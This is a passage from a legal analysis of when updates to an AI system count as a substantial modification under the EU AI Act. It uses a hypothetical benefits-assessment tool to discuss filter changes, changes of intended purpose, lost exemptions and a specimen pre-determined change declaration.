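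### Loosened output filter

Suppose the tool's filter blocks any assessment that mentions a claimant's nationality or health without citing a rule that makes that detail relevant. Case handlers complain that the filter also blocks many sound assessments, so the vendor loosens it.

The requirement most at stake is risk management under Article 9. The vendor will have identified the risk that the model relies on irrelevant personal characteristics, and named the filter as the measure that reduces this risk to an acceptable level. If the filter lets through more assessments that rely on such characteristics, that conclusion loses its support, even though the model is unchanged. Human oversight under Article 14 also becomes harder, because case handlers now have to catch the assessments that the filter used to stop.

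Loosening a filter that the risk assessment relied on should normally count as a substantial modification. The vendor could avoid this result by showing that another safeguard catches the same assessments, or that the filter had blocked only harmless ones. Loosening a filter that only corrected tone or spelling would not normally count. The same reasoning applies if the vendor lowers the score below which claims go to a closer manual review, because fewer doubtful claims would then be reviewed.

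A stricter filter usually raises less concern, but it can also cause problems. If it blocks most assessments of claims that involve disability, the case handlers lose the tool's help for those claimants.

### Compressed model

Vendors compress models to make them cheaper and faster. In quantisation, engineers store the model's internal numbers with less precision. In distillation, they train a smaller model to imitate the larger one.

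Distillation produces a new model with its own training run and errors, so describing it as the same model, only faster, would be misleading. The vendor should treat a distilled model like any other replacement, and an unforeseen replacement should nearly always count as a substantial modification.

Quantisation keeps the original model and often changes its answers little, so tests can plausibly show whether it affects compliance. The main concern under Article 15 is that any loss of accuracy may fall on unusual claims, which are few even in a large sample. A vendor that tests only typical claims could find almost no difference and miss, for example, new errors about people who have worked in several countries. Mild quantisation is an ordinary update if tests also show little change on rare types of claim, but this remains uncertain until the vendor has tested them.

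### Many small updates

A vendor can judge each update correctly and still end up with a very different tool. The monthly retraining that gradually lowers the approval rate for older claimants is one example. Small changes of different kinds can also add up. The vendor might make the prompt slightly stricter in March, loosen the filter slightly in June and send fewer claims to manual review in September. Each change might pass its own test, but together they would make the tool stricter and remove some of its protection against mistakes.

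A vendor could compare each new version with either the previous one or the version it originally assessed. One argument for using the previous version is that Article 3(23) refers to "a change", and the latest update is the change the vendor is deciding about. Comparing with the originally assessed version can also produce odd results. After eleven harmless updates, a trivial twelfth might take the tool past the limit and require the vendor to reassess it.

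The case for comparing an update with the originally assessed version is stronger than the case for comparing it with the previous one. The vendor demonstrated compliance for the original version, and that evidence becomes less relevant as the tool changes, whether through one update or several. If only the previous version mattered, a vendor could split a large change into small updates and never reassess anything. The Cyber Resilience Act guidance also uses the original assessment as a baseline. As Addleshaw Goddard describes it, the manufacturer asks whether an update brings risks that were not foreseen in the original risk assessment.

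The wording of Article 3(23) can cover this. The twelfth update is "a change", and because of it the initial assessment no longer shows that the tool is compliant. The vendor may find it unfair that such a small edit has this effect, but it could have chosen to reassess the tool earlier.

Comparing each update with the same fixed version sometimes also helps the vendor. If one retraining lowers the approval rate for older claimants by half a percentage point and the next raises it by the same amount, the rate returns to its original level. A vendor that compared each update only with the previous version would have to explain two shifts.

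A vendor should compare each update with the previous version, to find faults the update introduced, and with the assessed version, to decide whether the assessment still holds. It therefore needs to keep the assessed version, or at least a record of that version's recommendations on a fixed set of claims, since it may be unable to run a model that its supplier has retired.

CERRE's proposed periodic check would be less demanding than a comparison at every release, but CERRE does not specify how often it should take place. With an annual check, the decline for older claimants could continue for almost a year before anyone looked. If the vendor already has the fixed set of claims, rerunning it at each release adds little work and would reveal the trend within a few months.

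### How high the threshold should be

Industry's main argument for a high threshold, also made in CERRE's paper, is that a low one discourages vendors from improving their tools. The companies that gave CERRE support or input have an interest in a high threshold, although CERRE attributes the paper's views to its author alone. The argument is most persuasive for security fixes, because attackers can exploit a flaw while the vendor completes the paperwork.

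The Cybersecurity Coalition (2026), an industry group, raised similar concerns in the Commission's consultation on the Cyber Resilience Act guidance. It feared that a security update could bring an entire older product under the new law, and that every bug fix could restart the minimum five-year security support period. In the final guidance, the Commission clarified that only the substantially modified part of an older product has to comply, and that minor updates do not automatically start a new support period.

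These answers reduce what a modification costs the manufacturer without raising the threshold. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the guidance also says that manufacturers do not have to repeat tests after a substantial modification for aspects it did not affect. The Blue Guide has the same rule for products generally. If the Commission applied it to AI systems, a new assessment after a narrow change would be much cheaper than the first one, and the argument that a low threshold deters improvement would be somewhat weaker.

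The case for a low threshold rests on the interests of the people the system assesses. The questionnaire in AIOTI's *Targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high-risk* (2025) shows that the Commission invited civil-society organisations as well as companies to comment on substantial modification. But published civil-society comment on this threshold is hard to find, so the argument has to start from the Act's aim of protecting fundamental rights.

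A claimant does not choose the tool and usually cannot tell that it has changed. If a new version wrongly recommends refusing the claim, the claimant may go without money for weeks before an appeal succeeds, and people who don't appeal may never get the money. A new assessment takes place before the new version is released, while post-market monitoring can detect the error only after it has affected real claims. The vendor also has a commercial reason to conclude that its update changed nothing important, and a high threshold for substantial modification would make it easier to act on that conclusion without gathering evidence.

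More assessments under a low threshold would not necessarily mean more outside scrutiny, though, because most vendors of Annex III systems assess themselves. A vendor that had to produce a full file every fortnight would probably reuse the last one with a new date, and might assess a new model no more carefully than a corrected typo.

The better solution is to set a low threshold for checking an update and a higher one for reassessing the tool. Before each unforeseen update, the vendor would record what it is changing, which requirements the change could affect and what its tests found. It would carry out a new conformity assessment only if a real doubt remained. SCHUTZWERK's *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026) recommends a similar approach under the Cyber Resilience Act, in which the manufacturer reviews changes to interfaces, data flows, privileges and dependencies before each release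 and attaches a record of the review to the release. SCHUTZWERK stresses that this does not mean every update needs a new conformity assessment.

Such a record would add fairly little to a vendor's existing duties, since Article 11 of the AI Act already requires the vendor to keep its technical documentation up to date. It would also protect the vendor if a market surveillance authority later questioned an update. It would protect claimants less, because the vendor still judges its own update and an authority may never ask to see the record.

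## When an update changes the intended purpose

An unforeseen update is a substantial modification if it changes the tool's intended purpose, even if the tool still passes every test of accuracy and fairness. A vendor that checks only test results can miss such a change, because the intended purpose depends largely on what the vendor writes about the tool.

### How a vendor's words set the purpose

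Suppose the vendor assessed the benefits tool for new unemployment benefit claims, then told agencies in its next release notes that they could also use it for housing benefit. The model, prompt and filters have not changed, but the vendor has announced a new use. A case study on its website about a town that already uses the tool for housing benefit would have much the same effect.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) contain the most detailed official guidance on how to read such statements. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. Its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page still showed the text as a draft in September. The Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a blog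 post by the compliance company Secure Privacy, so details may still change.

The European Commission considers all of a provider's material together to determine a system's intended purpose, including contracts, terms of service and usage policies. If the material presents the system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission treats those uses as part of the intended purpose, especially where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or product positioning promote them. Any limit has to be clear, concrete and consistent across all the material.

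A vendor has to check its old exclusions against its new marketing. A writing assistant for public bodies might come with terms that forbid using it for decisions on individual claims. If a later product video shows a case handler asking it whether a claimant qualifies, the exclusion no longer protects the vendor, even though nobody has changed the terms or the software.

If an immigration office runs asylum applications through the benefits tool against the vendor's clear instructions, the tool's intended purpose stays the same. The Act calls such use "reasonably foreseeable misuse" if it was foreseeable. But if the vendor finds out and presents the office on its website as a satisfied asylum customer, it has probably made processing asylum applications part of the intended purpose.

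A court would probably accept that a new intended purpose can be a substantial modification even if the system has not otherwise changed. Article 3(23) does require "a change to an AI system", and on a strict reading the new purpose must result from that change. A vendor could reasonably argue this if only its advertising is new. The argument is weaker for new instructions, which the vendor must supply with a high-risk system and which are arguably part of it. Recital 128 mentions a change of purpose separately from technical changes, and CERRE treats the new purpose, not any technical change, as the trigger for a parallel rule in Article 25. The strict reading would also let a vendor assess a tool for one narrow use and then advertise the same software for any other.

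### A move to another listed use

CERRE thinks that a shift from one use listed in Annex III to another can be assumed to be substantial. In its example, a retailer uses a hiring tool that the vendor assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department reconfigures the tool to also evaluate existing employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. CERRE says these changes are probably a substantial modification if the initial assessment did not anticipate them.

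Both uses in this example belong to the employment area of Annex III, but recruitment and the management of existing staff are separate entries within it. The comparison should therefore be between entries, not between the eight broad areas. Point 6 on law enforcement also has separate entries for assessing who may become a victim of crime and who may offend. A police tool that a vendor assessed for spotting likely victims of domestic violence could probably identify likely perpetrators from much the same records. The vendor's risk analysis would cover mistakes that leave someone without protection, but not those that put an innocent person under suspicion.

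Dropping a use is less of a concern. If the vendor assessed a tool for both unemployment and housing benefit and then withdraws it from housing, the intended purpose has changed. But the original assessment still covers the remaining use, so it would make little sense to require a new one.

### A wider use within the same entry

Whether the intended purpose has changed is harder to decide when a vendor extends a tool to more benefits or more groups of people within one entry. CERRE finds this ambiguous and asks the Commission to clarify how significant the extension must be. Its example is a company that extends the hiring tool from entry-level shop jobs to every job it advertises, with no new data or functions.

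The wording of Article 3(23) favours a strict answer. It refers to the purpose for which the system "has been assessed", not to an entry in Annex III, and the definition of intended purpose includes the specific context and conditions of use. An assessment of a hiring system for entry-level shop jobs therefore does not cover using it to find a finance director. But if every extension counted, a vendor would have to reassess the benefits tool before extending it to one more type of seasonal worker.

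The entry itself would be a poor boundary because some entries are very broad. The European Commission's draft guidelines list sickness, maternity, invalidity, old-age, unemployment and housing benefits under point 5(a), along with healthcare and social services such as childcare. Unemployment benefit depends mainly on a person's work record, while invalidity benefit depends on medical evidence, so a tool that assesses one well may assess the other poorly.

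A better test is whether the evidence in the initial assessment covers the new use. If a second agency buys the benefits tool for the same kind of claim under the same law, the purpose has not changed. Nor does it change if the tool is extended to seasonal workers and the vendor's test data already included enough of them. But extending the tool from employees to self-employed people, whose income is irregular and who hardly appear in the test data, should count as a new purpose. So should extending it from unemployment benefit to invalidity benefit.

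A vendor that finds the tool just as accurate on invalidity claims still needs a new assessment, because the original one did not cover that benefit. The vendor already has much of the evidence for the new assessment.

A vendor could avoid the problem by describing the purpose broadly from the start, for instance as "social security benefits". It would then have to show that the tool works for all of them. The European Commission also expects a provider to describe each context in which it intends the system to be used. If the file names twenty benefits but contains tests for only one, the assessment is defective, and the vendor should not be able to rely on it to extend the tool to the other nineteen.

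### A new function

A new function can change the purpose even if the tool deals with the same people and the same benefit. Suppose the vendor assessed the benefits tool for recommending whether to grant new claims, and an update then makes it search past payments for money the agency could reclaim. Point 5(a) covers both tasks, but the search should count as a new purpose because a mistake in it leaves a person with a debt for money they may already have spent. A button that rewrites the recommendation in simpler language should not count as a new purpose, because it serves the one the vendor has already assessed. The vendor still has to check that the rewriting does not distort the reasons.

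Many court search tools are not high-risk to begin with, but an update can make them so. The European Commission considers that a tool that finds case law by keyword or area of law generally falls outside point 8(a). It is likely to be high-risk once it draws legal conclusions from what it finds. A tool that starts to recommend outcomes is clearly past that point, but a smaller change can be enough. If the new version analyses the facts of a case, selects precedents and suggests how they apply, it assists the judge in applying the law, even if the vendor describes the update as an improvement to search.

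The draft does not make this distinction very clear. The Commission treats a public case-law database with natural-language search and automatic summaries as exempt, but elsewhere it describes identifying the relevant legal aspects and summarising the text as likely to be high-risk. The difference seems to be whether the tool works from the facts of a particular case. But a judge can type those facts into a natural-language search box, so the vendor of such a database may not know which description fits its product.

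A search tool outside Annex III had no conformity assessment before the update, so it has no assessed purpose to compare with the new one. The same is true of tools that fall within Annex III but are exempt.

### When an update ends an exemption

According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, an Annex III system is exempt from high-risk status if the provider intends it only to perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of a completed human activity, detect patterns in past decisions but not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review, or perform a preparatory task. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. The provider itself decides whether its system qualifies, but it must document its reasons before release and register the system in an EU database.

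The Commission tried to abolish this registration in the Omnibus but failed, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The EU only reduced the information that providers must submit.

An apparently modest update can end the exemption. The examples in the European Commission's draft suggest several ways:

- **Judging the material.** A tool may sort the documents in a visa file into fixed folders. If it starts to label them "useful" or "less useful", it is no longer performing a narrow procedural task.
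- **Adding a module.** The Commission's example of a high-risk tool for near-identical court cases could be exempt if it only extracted the facts from each claim. Once the vendor adds the search and drafting modules, the Commission assesses the combination as one system.
- **Changing the conditions of use.** A tool that transcribes and summarises interviews with benefit applicants is exempt in so far as the case handler is present and can check the summary. If the vendor starts to recommend the tool for interviews without a case handler, that reason disappears, although the software is the same.
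- **Profiling.** A document-sorting tool that begins to predict which claimants are unreliable is evaluating personal characteristics. It is then high-risk even if the rest of its work is preparatory.

The vendor can't keep the exemption just by requiring a human to approve the output. The Commission considers human involvement relevant only as evidence that the tool's own task is procedural, preparatory or limited to improving finished work.

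Article 3(23) can't be applied properly when a tool loses its exemption, because the definition depends on which changes were planned for in the initial conformity assessment and which purpose was assessed. The vendor never carried out that assessment. The documentation behind the exemption can't replace it, because the documentation explains why the tool is not high-risk and does not show that the tool meets Articles 9 to 15. Without an initial assessment, the vendor also can't have validly declared the change in advance.

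### If the vendor makes the change

The ordinary classification rules in Article 6(2) fill this gap. They make a system with an Annex III purpose high-risk unless an exemption applies, and none applies after the update. The vendor must therefore carry out a first conformity assessment and meet the other duties of a high-risk provider before it releases the new version. This is likely to take more work than reassessing a tool after a substantial modification, because the vendor has no earlier assessment to reuse.

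The sensible reading is that the updated tool is a new system, which the vendor supplies for the first time when it releases the update. If a customer made the same change, the customer would take on all the duties of a provider under Article 25, and it would be odd if the vendor could avoid those duties by making the change itself. The vendor might still argue that it placed the tool on the market years ago, when the tool was exempt, and that an update for existing customers is not a new placing on the market. The Act does not seem to address this argument explicitly.

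### If someone else makes the change

The text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page covers distributors, importers, deployers and other third parties. Under Article 25(1)(c), any of them becomes the provider if it modifies the intended purpose of a system that has not been classified as high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk. This applies both to exempt tools and to tools that were outside Annex III, including general-purpose assistants. (Article 25(1)(b) contains the similar rule for systems that are already high-risk.)

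In CERRE's clearest example, a company licenses a general-purpose chat system and uses it to build a recruiting tool that ranks applicants from their CVs. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system. CERRE is less sure about an employer that gives all its staff a general assistant, which some HR staff then use to compare candidates. If that use made the employer a provider, many organisations would become providers almost by accident.

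The same could happen at a benefits agency where case handlers use a general assistant. An employee who breaks the agency's rules by pasting in a claim has probably misused the assistant without changing its purpose on the agency's behalf. But if the agency writes a standard prompt for checking eligibility and tells staff to use it, it has given the assistant a new purpose. Many cases will fall between these two. CERRE also doubts that Article 25(1)(c) suits AI agents that drift into a high-risk task by themselves, because nobody has decided to use them for it.

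When a third party becomes the provider, the original provider no longer counts as the provider of that specific system, but it must cooperate with the new one. Since the Omnibus, this duty explicitly includes, where relevant, supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. The European Union also made breaches subject to fines.

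The original provider does not have to cooperate if it has "clearly specified" that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. Excluding high-risk uses can therefore help a vendor in two ways. It can keep the vendor's own product out of the high-risk category, and it can leave a customer that ignores the exclusion to do the assessment without the vendor's help. CERRE asks what form such a restriction should take and whether it needs technical safeguards. Applying the standard from the draft classification guidelines would be consistent, and an exclusion that the vendor's own marketing contradicts would then not count as clear. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle this.

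### What authorities can do under Article 80

A market surveillance authority can act against a tool that has lost its exemption without proving that an update was a substantial modification. Under the procedure on the European Commission's *Article 80* page, it needs sufficient reason to think that a system the provider classified as exempt is high-risk. It then evaluates the system against the conditions in Article 6(3) and the Commission's guidelines. This suits updates well because the authority can examine the current tool without needing an assessed version for comparison.

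If the authority finds that the tool is high-risk, it must require the provider to bring it into compliance and can set a deadline. The provider has to correct every affected system it has made available in the EU, and it faces fines if it misses the deadline. If the provider doesn't correct the problem adequately, the authority can take provisional measures, such as restricting the tool or withdrawing it from the market.

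Article 80 also provides for fines where the provider misclassified the tool to get around the high-risk requirements. Such fines may be hard to impose if the exemption was justified at release and a later update ended it, because the vendor could say that its classification was correct at the time. An authority would have a better case if the vendor had reviewed the exemption after the update and kept it without a plausible reason, or had split a feature into separate modules to make each look harmless.

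The article has two practical limits. First, it refers to systems that the provider classified as non-high-risk under Article 6(3), so it does not clearly cover a court search tool that the vendor always considered outside Annex III. An authority might have to rely on its more general powers for such a tool. Second, the authority has to notice the change. It can consult the EU database, but an entry that describes a document-sorting tool will not show that the tool now ranks claimants unless the vendor updates the entry.

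Under the Omnibus, the EU's AI Office, which is part of the Commission, alone supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. If a model supplier sold its own benefits tool, the Office would therefore decide whether an update had ended the exemption. National authorities still supervise tools for the administration of justice, even if the same company built both the tool and the model.

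## Changes declared in advance

A vendor can predict some updates when it first assesses its tool. The vendor of the benefits tool knows that it will retrain the scoring component on newer claims, and that its supplier will one day retire the language model. If the initial assessment covers such an update, the update is not a substantial modification under Article 3(23). The vendor can release it without a new conformity assessment, even if it changes the tool's accuracy.

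Declaring a change in advance exempts the vendor only from a new conformity assessment. The tool must still meet Articles 9 to 15 after every update, so a retraining that leaves it too inaccurate is unlawful even if the vendor described the retraining carefully beforehand.

### The provisions on pre-determined changes

Five provisions deal with these changes, and they do not quite match.

Article 3(23) excludes changes that the provider foresaw *or* planned in the initial assessment. A vendor can foresee a change without having decided to make it, so its file can cover contingencies such as the supplier withdrawing the model at three months' notice.

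The second sentence of Article 43(4), which myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4* reproduces in full, covers high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release. Changes to such a system "and its performance" are not substantial modifications if the provider pre-determined them at the initial assessment and included them in the technical documentation. So the provider has to settle in advance both what will change and how well the system will perform afterwards.

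Under Annex IV, point 2(f), the provider must describe any pre-determined changes and the resulting performance in detail in the documentation, and explain the technical solutions that will keep the system compliant. For the scoring component, one such solution might be an automatic test that blocks the release of any version below a set accuracy.

Article 13(3)(c) requires the provider to include the pre-determined changes in the instructions for use, so the agency should know about them before it starts using the tool. The provision does not require a notice each time the vendor makes one of these changes. Article 43(4) doesn't make this disclosure a condition of the exemption, but Article 13 is one of the high-risk requirements, so a vendor that leaves its planned changes out of the instructions has a flaw in its initial assessment. The instructions also give the agency its own copy of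 the plan, so it can tell if the vendor later rewrites it.

The last sentence of Recital 128 states the same exemption as the second sentence of Article 43(4), with two differences. In the European Commission's text, the recital explains learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". It also exempts changes only if they were "assessed" at the time of the conformity assessment, a condition the article only implies.

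### Tools that do not learn by themselves

The benefits tool does not adapt automatically. The vendor's engineers retrain the scoring component, test the result and release it, and they decide when to switch to another language model. If the exemption for pre-determined changes covers only systems that continue to learn, the vendor cannot declare either update in advance.

The argument that it can has three premises:

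1. The Act requires a new conformity assessment only after a substantial modification.
2. A change that the provider foresaw or planned in the initial assessment is not a substantial modification, whatever kind of system it affects.
3. A provider can foresee or plan a retraining, or a replacement of the model, in the initial assessment.

Article 43(4) directly supports premise 1, at least for tools that vendors assess themselves. If an outside body has issued a certificate, the vendor must also follow the procedure for telling that body about changes.

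Premise 2 is the disputed one. The case against it starts from the second sentence of Article 43(4), which exempts pre-determined changes to systems that continue to learn. That sentence would be unnecessary if Article 3(23) already excluded every foreseen change to every system. Courts try to avoid interpretations that make part of a law redundant, and EU courts usually read exceptions narrowly. The recital also refers to automatic adaptation, which makes it hard to read "learn" as covering an engineer who uploads a new version.

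But the narrow reading also creates a redundancy, because the words "not foreseen or planned" would have no effect for any system that does not learn after release, which today probably means most systems. On the broad reading, the sentence in Article 43(4) still has a use. A tool that adjusts itself after every correction by a case handler may change thousands of times a month, and nobody can foresee each change. The sentence makes clear that the provider can instead set limits for the whole process, and it makes documentation an express condition.

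The drafting history supports the same reading. The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 already contained the sentence about learning systems, but its definition of substantial modification did not mention foreseen changes. The legislators added "not foreseen or planned" to the definition later, which they did not need to do if they wanted to help only learning systems.

The narrow reading would also give vendors a perverse incentive to stop checking updates before release. A vendor whose engineers check every retrained version would need a new assessment each time, but it could gain the exemption by letting its tool retrain and update itself overnight without that check.

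The limited guidance available tends to support the broad reading, though none of it binds a court. CERRE treats the two provisions as separate routes. When the vendor of the hiring tool replaces the language model, CERRE asks whether the initial assessment anticipated the update or whether the exemption for learning systems covers it. The planned recalibration in its hospital example also probably falls outside the rule, although the provider made that change itself, in a single release.

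CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), a draft European standard on quality management, has a clause on pre-determined changes. The clause seems to apply to continuous learning "and other situations", though the sentence describing this is clumsily punctuated.

The official medical-device guidance is less clear. *MDCG 2025-6*, an FAQ by the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG, 2025) on how the AI Act and the medical device rules interact, covers when changes to a high-risk AI device are not substantial modifications. The MDCG also wrote the flowchart for software changes, and the AI Board, which represents the member states under the AI Act, endorsed the FAQ too. The FAQ's answer begins with devices that continue to learn, then states the rule on pre-determined changes without repeating that limit, so either side could cite it.

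The broad reading of premise 2 is clearly stronger, but a vendor that relies on it before the Commission issues its guidelines takes some legal risk. The vendor can reduce that risk by meeting the conditions of Article 43(4), even though its tool does not keep learning after release.

### Assessing a version that does not exist yet

Premise 3 raises a more practical problem. A conformity assessment is supposed to demonstrate compliance, and it is hard to see how a vendor can do that for a version it has not yet built.

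The vendor can assess the procedure that will produce a future version: the data it will use, the limits it will keep to, the tests it will run and the results that would stop a release. The Act plainly accepts this for learning systems, since their future versions do not exist at the time of the assessment either.

Retraining is well suited to being declared in advance because the method and data sources stay the same, so evidence about the assessed version remains partly relevant to the next one. The vendor can also simulate retraining before it releases the tool. It could train the scoring component on claims up to 2023 and test it on claims from 2024, then move both dates forward a year and repeat. Several such runs would show how much accuracy usually shifts from one retraining to the next, and for which claimants. The vendor can include these results in the file before release as evidence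 about the planned change.

A model replacement is harder to test in advance, because the results of the last replacement are little guide to the next. Almost all the evidence has to come from tests that the vendor runs when the new model arrives. Fixing those tests and their pass marks beforehand stops the vendor from choosing flattering tests after seeing the results. But tests find only the faults that someone thought to look for, and a new model might have others, such as writing more persuasive reasons when it is wrong. If the vendor's plan is only to test later, it starts to look like a new conformity assessment without the formalities.

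So the answer for model replacements depends on how much the vendor knows about the new model:

- If the successor is already available for testing, the vendor can test it during the initial assessment and include the results. It should then be able to declare the replacement in advance.
- If the vendor can say only that it will move to the next version from the same supplier, its position is defensible at best. Versions from one supplier often share an interface and a style, but they can still differ a lot in how they judge a claim.
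- If the declaration allows any model "of equal or better quality" from any supplier, it should fail, because the vendor has assessed nothing about the models that it covers.

All of these assume that the vendor decides when to switch. Whether the vendor can pre-declare changes that the supplier makes on its own is a separate question.

### How specific a declaration must be

The statement "We may move to a newer model" in a technical file falls well short of the detailed description in Annex IV. It does not identify the model, give the performance the vendor expects or explain what will keep the tool compliant. The vendor has foreseen the replacement in the everyday sense, but has not determined anything in advance if no move to a newer model could breach the declaration.

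A usable plan describes the change and its limits, the tests and the results needed to pass, and how to roll back to the old version. An outsider can then check whether the plan covers any later update. The limits matter as much as the tests because they exclude changes whose risks the vendor never considered. Rollback is for faults that appear only in use.

The Act contains no template for such a plan. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, has one for devices that use AI, called a predetermined change control plan. The current version is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced a text from December 2024. It is guidance, so manufacturers may take another approach that satisfies the law. The FDA recommends three parts:

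- **A description of modifications.** The manufacturer sets out the specific changes that it plans. As Vecchione reports in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the FDA wants a list of the changes with a specific reason for each.
- **A modification protocol.** The manufacturer explains how it will develop, validate and introduce the changes. In the FDA's 2024 text, the protocol covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures, and the manufacturer has to link each planned change to the relevant parts of the protocol.
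- **An impact assessment.** The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will reduce the risks.

The FDA expects a plan to contain a limited number of modifications and a specific description of each, according to *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025), an article about the December 2024 version of the agency's guidance. The guidance applies to AI-enabled devices in general, so a manufacturer can plan an ordinary retraining without having to argue that its device "continues to learn". Some modifications still require a new submission even when the manufacturer has a plan. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the FDA explains when this applies, with a flowchart and example scenarios.

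The main difference from the AI Act is who reviews the plan. The FDA reviews it before the device goes on sale, as part of the manufacturer's application, and can object if it is vague. Under the AI Act, the vendor of the benefits tool writes and approves its own plan. An authority may first read it after something has gone wrong, when vague wording will look like an excuse, so the vendor has good reason to be at least as specific as the FDA would require.

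For devices in the EU, the MDCG requires pre-determined changes to be "clearly specified" and "adaptable to the device's evolving nature". These requirements are in tension, but a manufacturer can satisfy both by fixing the limits and the tests while letting the device vary within those limits. The MDCG also asks for a detailed description of the performance expected at the start, and for mechanisms to validate and manage later changes. If the manufacturer does all this, the change does not count as a change to the certified device under the medical device rules either.

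Later guidance may change or add to the FAQ's advice on devices. In June 2025, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum was working on guidance about change control plans, and the MDCG expected future EU guidance to build on that work.

### What the quality management standard adds

The draft standard from CEN-CENELEC goes further into detail than the FAQ. Its list of what the technical documentation can include resembles the FDA's plan:

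- the planned changes and their expected effect on performance;
- a way to identify each version, so that a regulator does not judge one version by another's documents;
- a step-by-step procedure with the data, the test methods and numerical limits or other measures for accepting the results;
- the update process, with any messages or training that users need;
- an assessment of the risks, of how one change affects another, and of the cumulative impact of all of them.

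Under the draft, providers can also use tests to confirm that a planned change does not affect the system's intended purpose or increase the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It would be sensible to limit any declaration to changes that meet both conditions.

Nearly all of this is optional, because the draft standard uses "can" instead of "shall". The mandatory requirements are more general. A provider must have a process for managing changes, including unintended ones, and its technical documentation must reflect all versions of the product, including pre-determined changes.

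The draft dates from October 2025, and the wording of the final standard may differ. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the publication of the final standard, EN 18286:2026, in July. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Commission has since cited it in the Official Journal, with effect from 14 October 2026. The citation gives the standard legal weight, mostly in helping a provider show that it has the quality management system required by Article 17, including procedures for managing modifications. A vendor can follow those procedures and still have a plan too vague to exempt a particular update.

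### A specimen declaration

Suppose the vendor assesses the benefits tool with version 4 of the supplier's language model, and the tool's accuracy is 91% overall and 88% for self-employed claimants. Version 5 is already available for testing, and the vendor has run the test claims on it and put the results in the file. The vendor could then include the following declaration in the technical documentation, with a plain summary in the instructions for the agency. The figures are invented, and a real plan would also have to justify the number of test claims.

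1. **Changes covered.** (a) Up to four times a year, the vendor retrains the scoring component. (b) Once, within 18 months of this assessment, the vendor replaces version 4 of the language model with version 5 from the same supplier. The vendor never makes both changes in one release.
2. **Bounds.** Retraining uses claims from the previous 24 months, the same databases and fields, and the same training method. For version 5, the vendor may adapt the layout of the system prompt, but not the criteria for judging a claim. The filters, the threshold for manual review, the benefits and the groups of claimants stay as assessed.
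3. **Data checks.** Before each retraining, reviewers who have not seen the tool's recommendations decide a random sample of the new claims. If they disagree with more than 5% of the recorded decisions, the vendor does not use the data.
4. **Tests.** The vendor runs the new version and the assessed version on the same fixed set of past claims. It then tests the new version on recent claims and repeats the security and logging tests from this assessment.
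5. **Pass marks.** On both sets of claims, accuracy is at least 90% overall and at least 86% for each of these groups: self-employed people, people over 55, carers, casual workers and people who have worked in several countries. On the fixed set, each group's approval rate is within two percentage points of the rate under the assessed version. The new version resists every attack that the assessed version resisted, and its logs are complete.
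6. **Effect on case handlers.** Before the move to version 5, case handlers review a set of recommendations that contains deliberate errors. They catch at least as large a share of the errors as they did with version 4.
7. **Release and rollback.** The agency receives the results and revised instructions 30 days before each release. The vendor keeps the previous version ready for 90 days, and restores it within one working day if accuracy in use falls below a pass mark.
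8. **Expiry.** The declaration does not cover an update that misses a pass mark, or any update later than 24 months after this assessment.

The pass marks in point 5 are slightly below the tool's accuracy at release. The vendor may set them there, but it must then show in its initial assessment that a tool with 90% accuracy overall, and 86% for self-employed claimants, would still meet Article 15. Otherwise it could release a tool whose accuracy it has never shown to be sufficient.

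Point 3 is included because a tool that learns partly from its own earlier output can score well on accuracy tests. Independent reviewers give the vendor something else to compare with the recorded decisions.

Point 7 has a practical weakness because the vendor can restore version 4 only while the supplier still offers it. If the vendor waits to update until the month the model is retired, it cannot roll back, so the update falls outside the declaration.

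### One update inside the declaration and one outside

In March, the vendor retrains the scoring component on recent claims. The reviewers disagree with 3% of the recorded decisions. On both sets of claims, the new version reaches 92% accuracy overall and 87% for self-employed people, and all the other groups pass. On the fixed set, the approval rate for people over 55 is half a percentage point lower than under the assessed version. The security and logging tests show no problems.

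This update is not a substantial modification because the declaration covers it, even though the tool has become slightly less accurate for self-employed people. Without the declaration, the vendor would have had to consider whether that decline raised a real doubt about compliance, a question it instead settled before it knew how the update would perform. The vendor still has to record the tests, update its documentation and send the agency the results.

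In June, the vendor finds a cheaper language model from a different supplier. The new model meets every pass mark, but the vendor can't treat the switch as covered, because the declaration covers only version 5 from the current supplier.

The vendor chose its tests partly with version 5 in mind, after a trial showed where that model tends to go wrong. The file contains no trial of the cheaper model and no analysis of its risks, so nobody knows whether the tests would catch its typical mistakes. This weakens any objection from the vendor that the pass marks protect claimants whoever made the model.

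The switch isn't automatically a substantial modification just because it falls outside the declaration. The vendor has to judge it like any other unforeseen model replacement. That will nearly always mean a new assessment, in which the vendor can reuse its June test results.

### Would broad declarations empty the rule?

Most vendors of Annex III systems assess their own systems, so a vendor could try to cover every future update by stating in its technical documentation that it "may replace or retrain any component, provided the system continues to meet the requirements". If that statement counted as foreseeing every update, all vendors would include it, and Article 43(4) would never require a new assessment.

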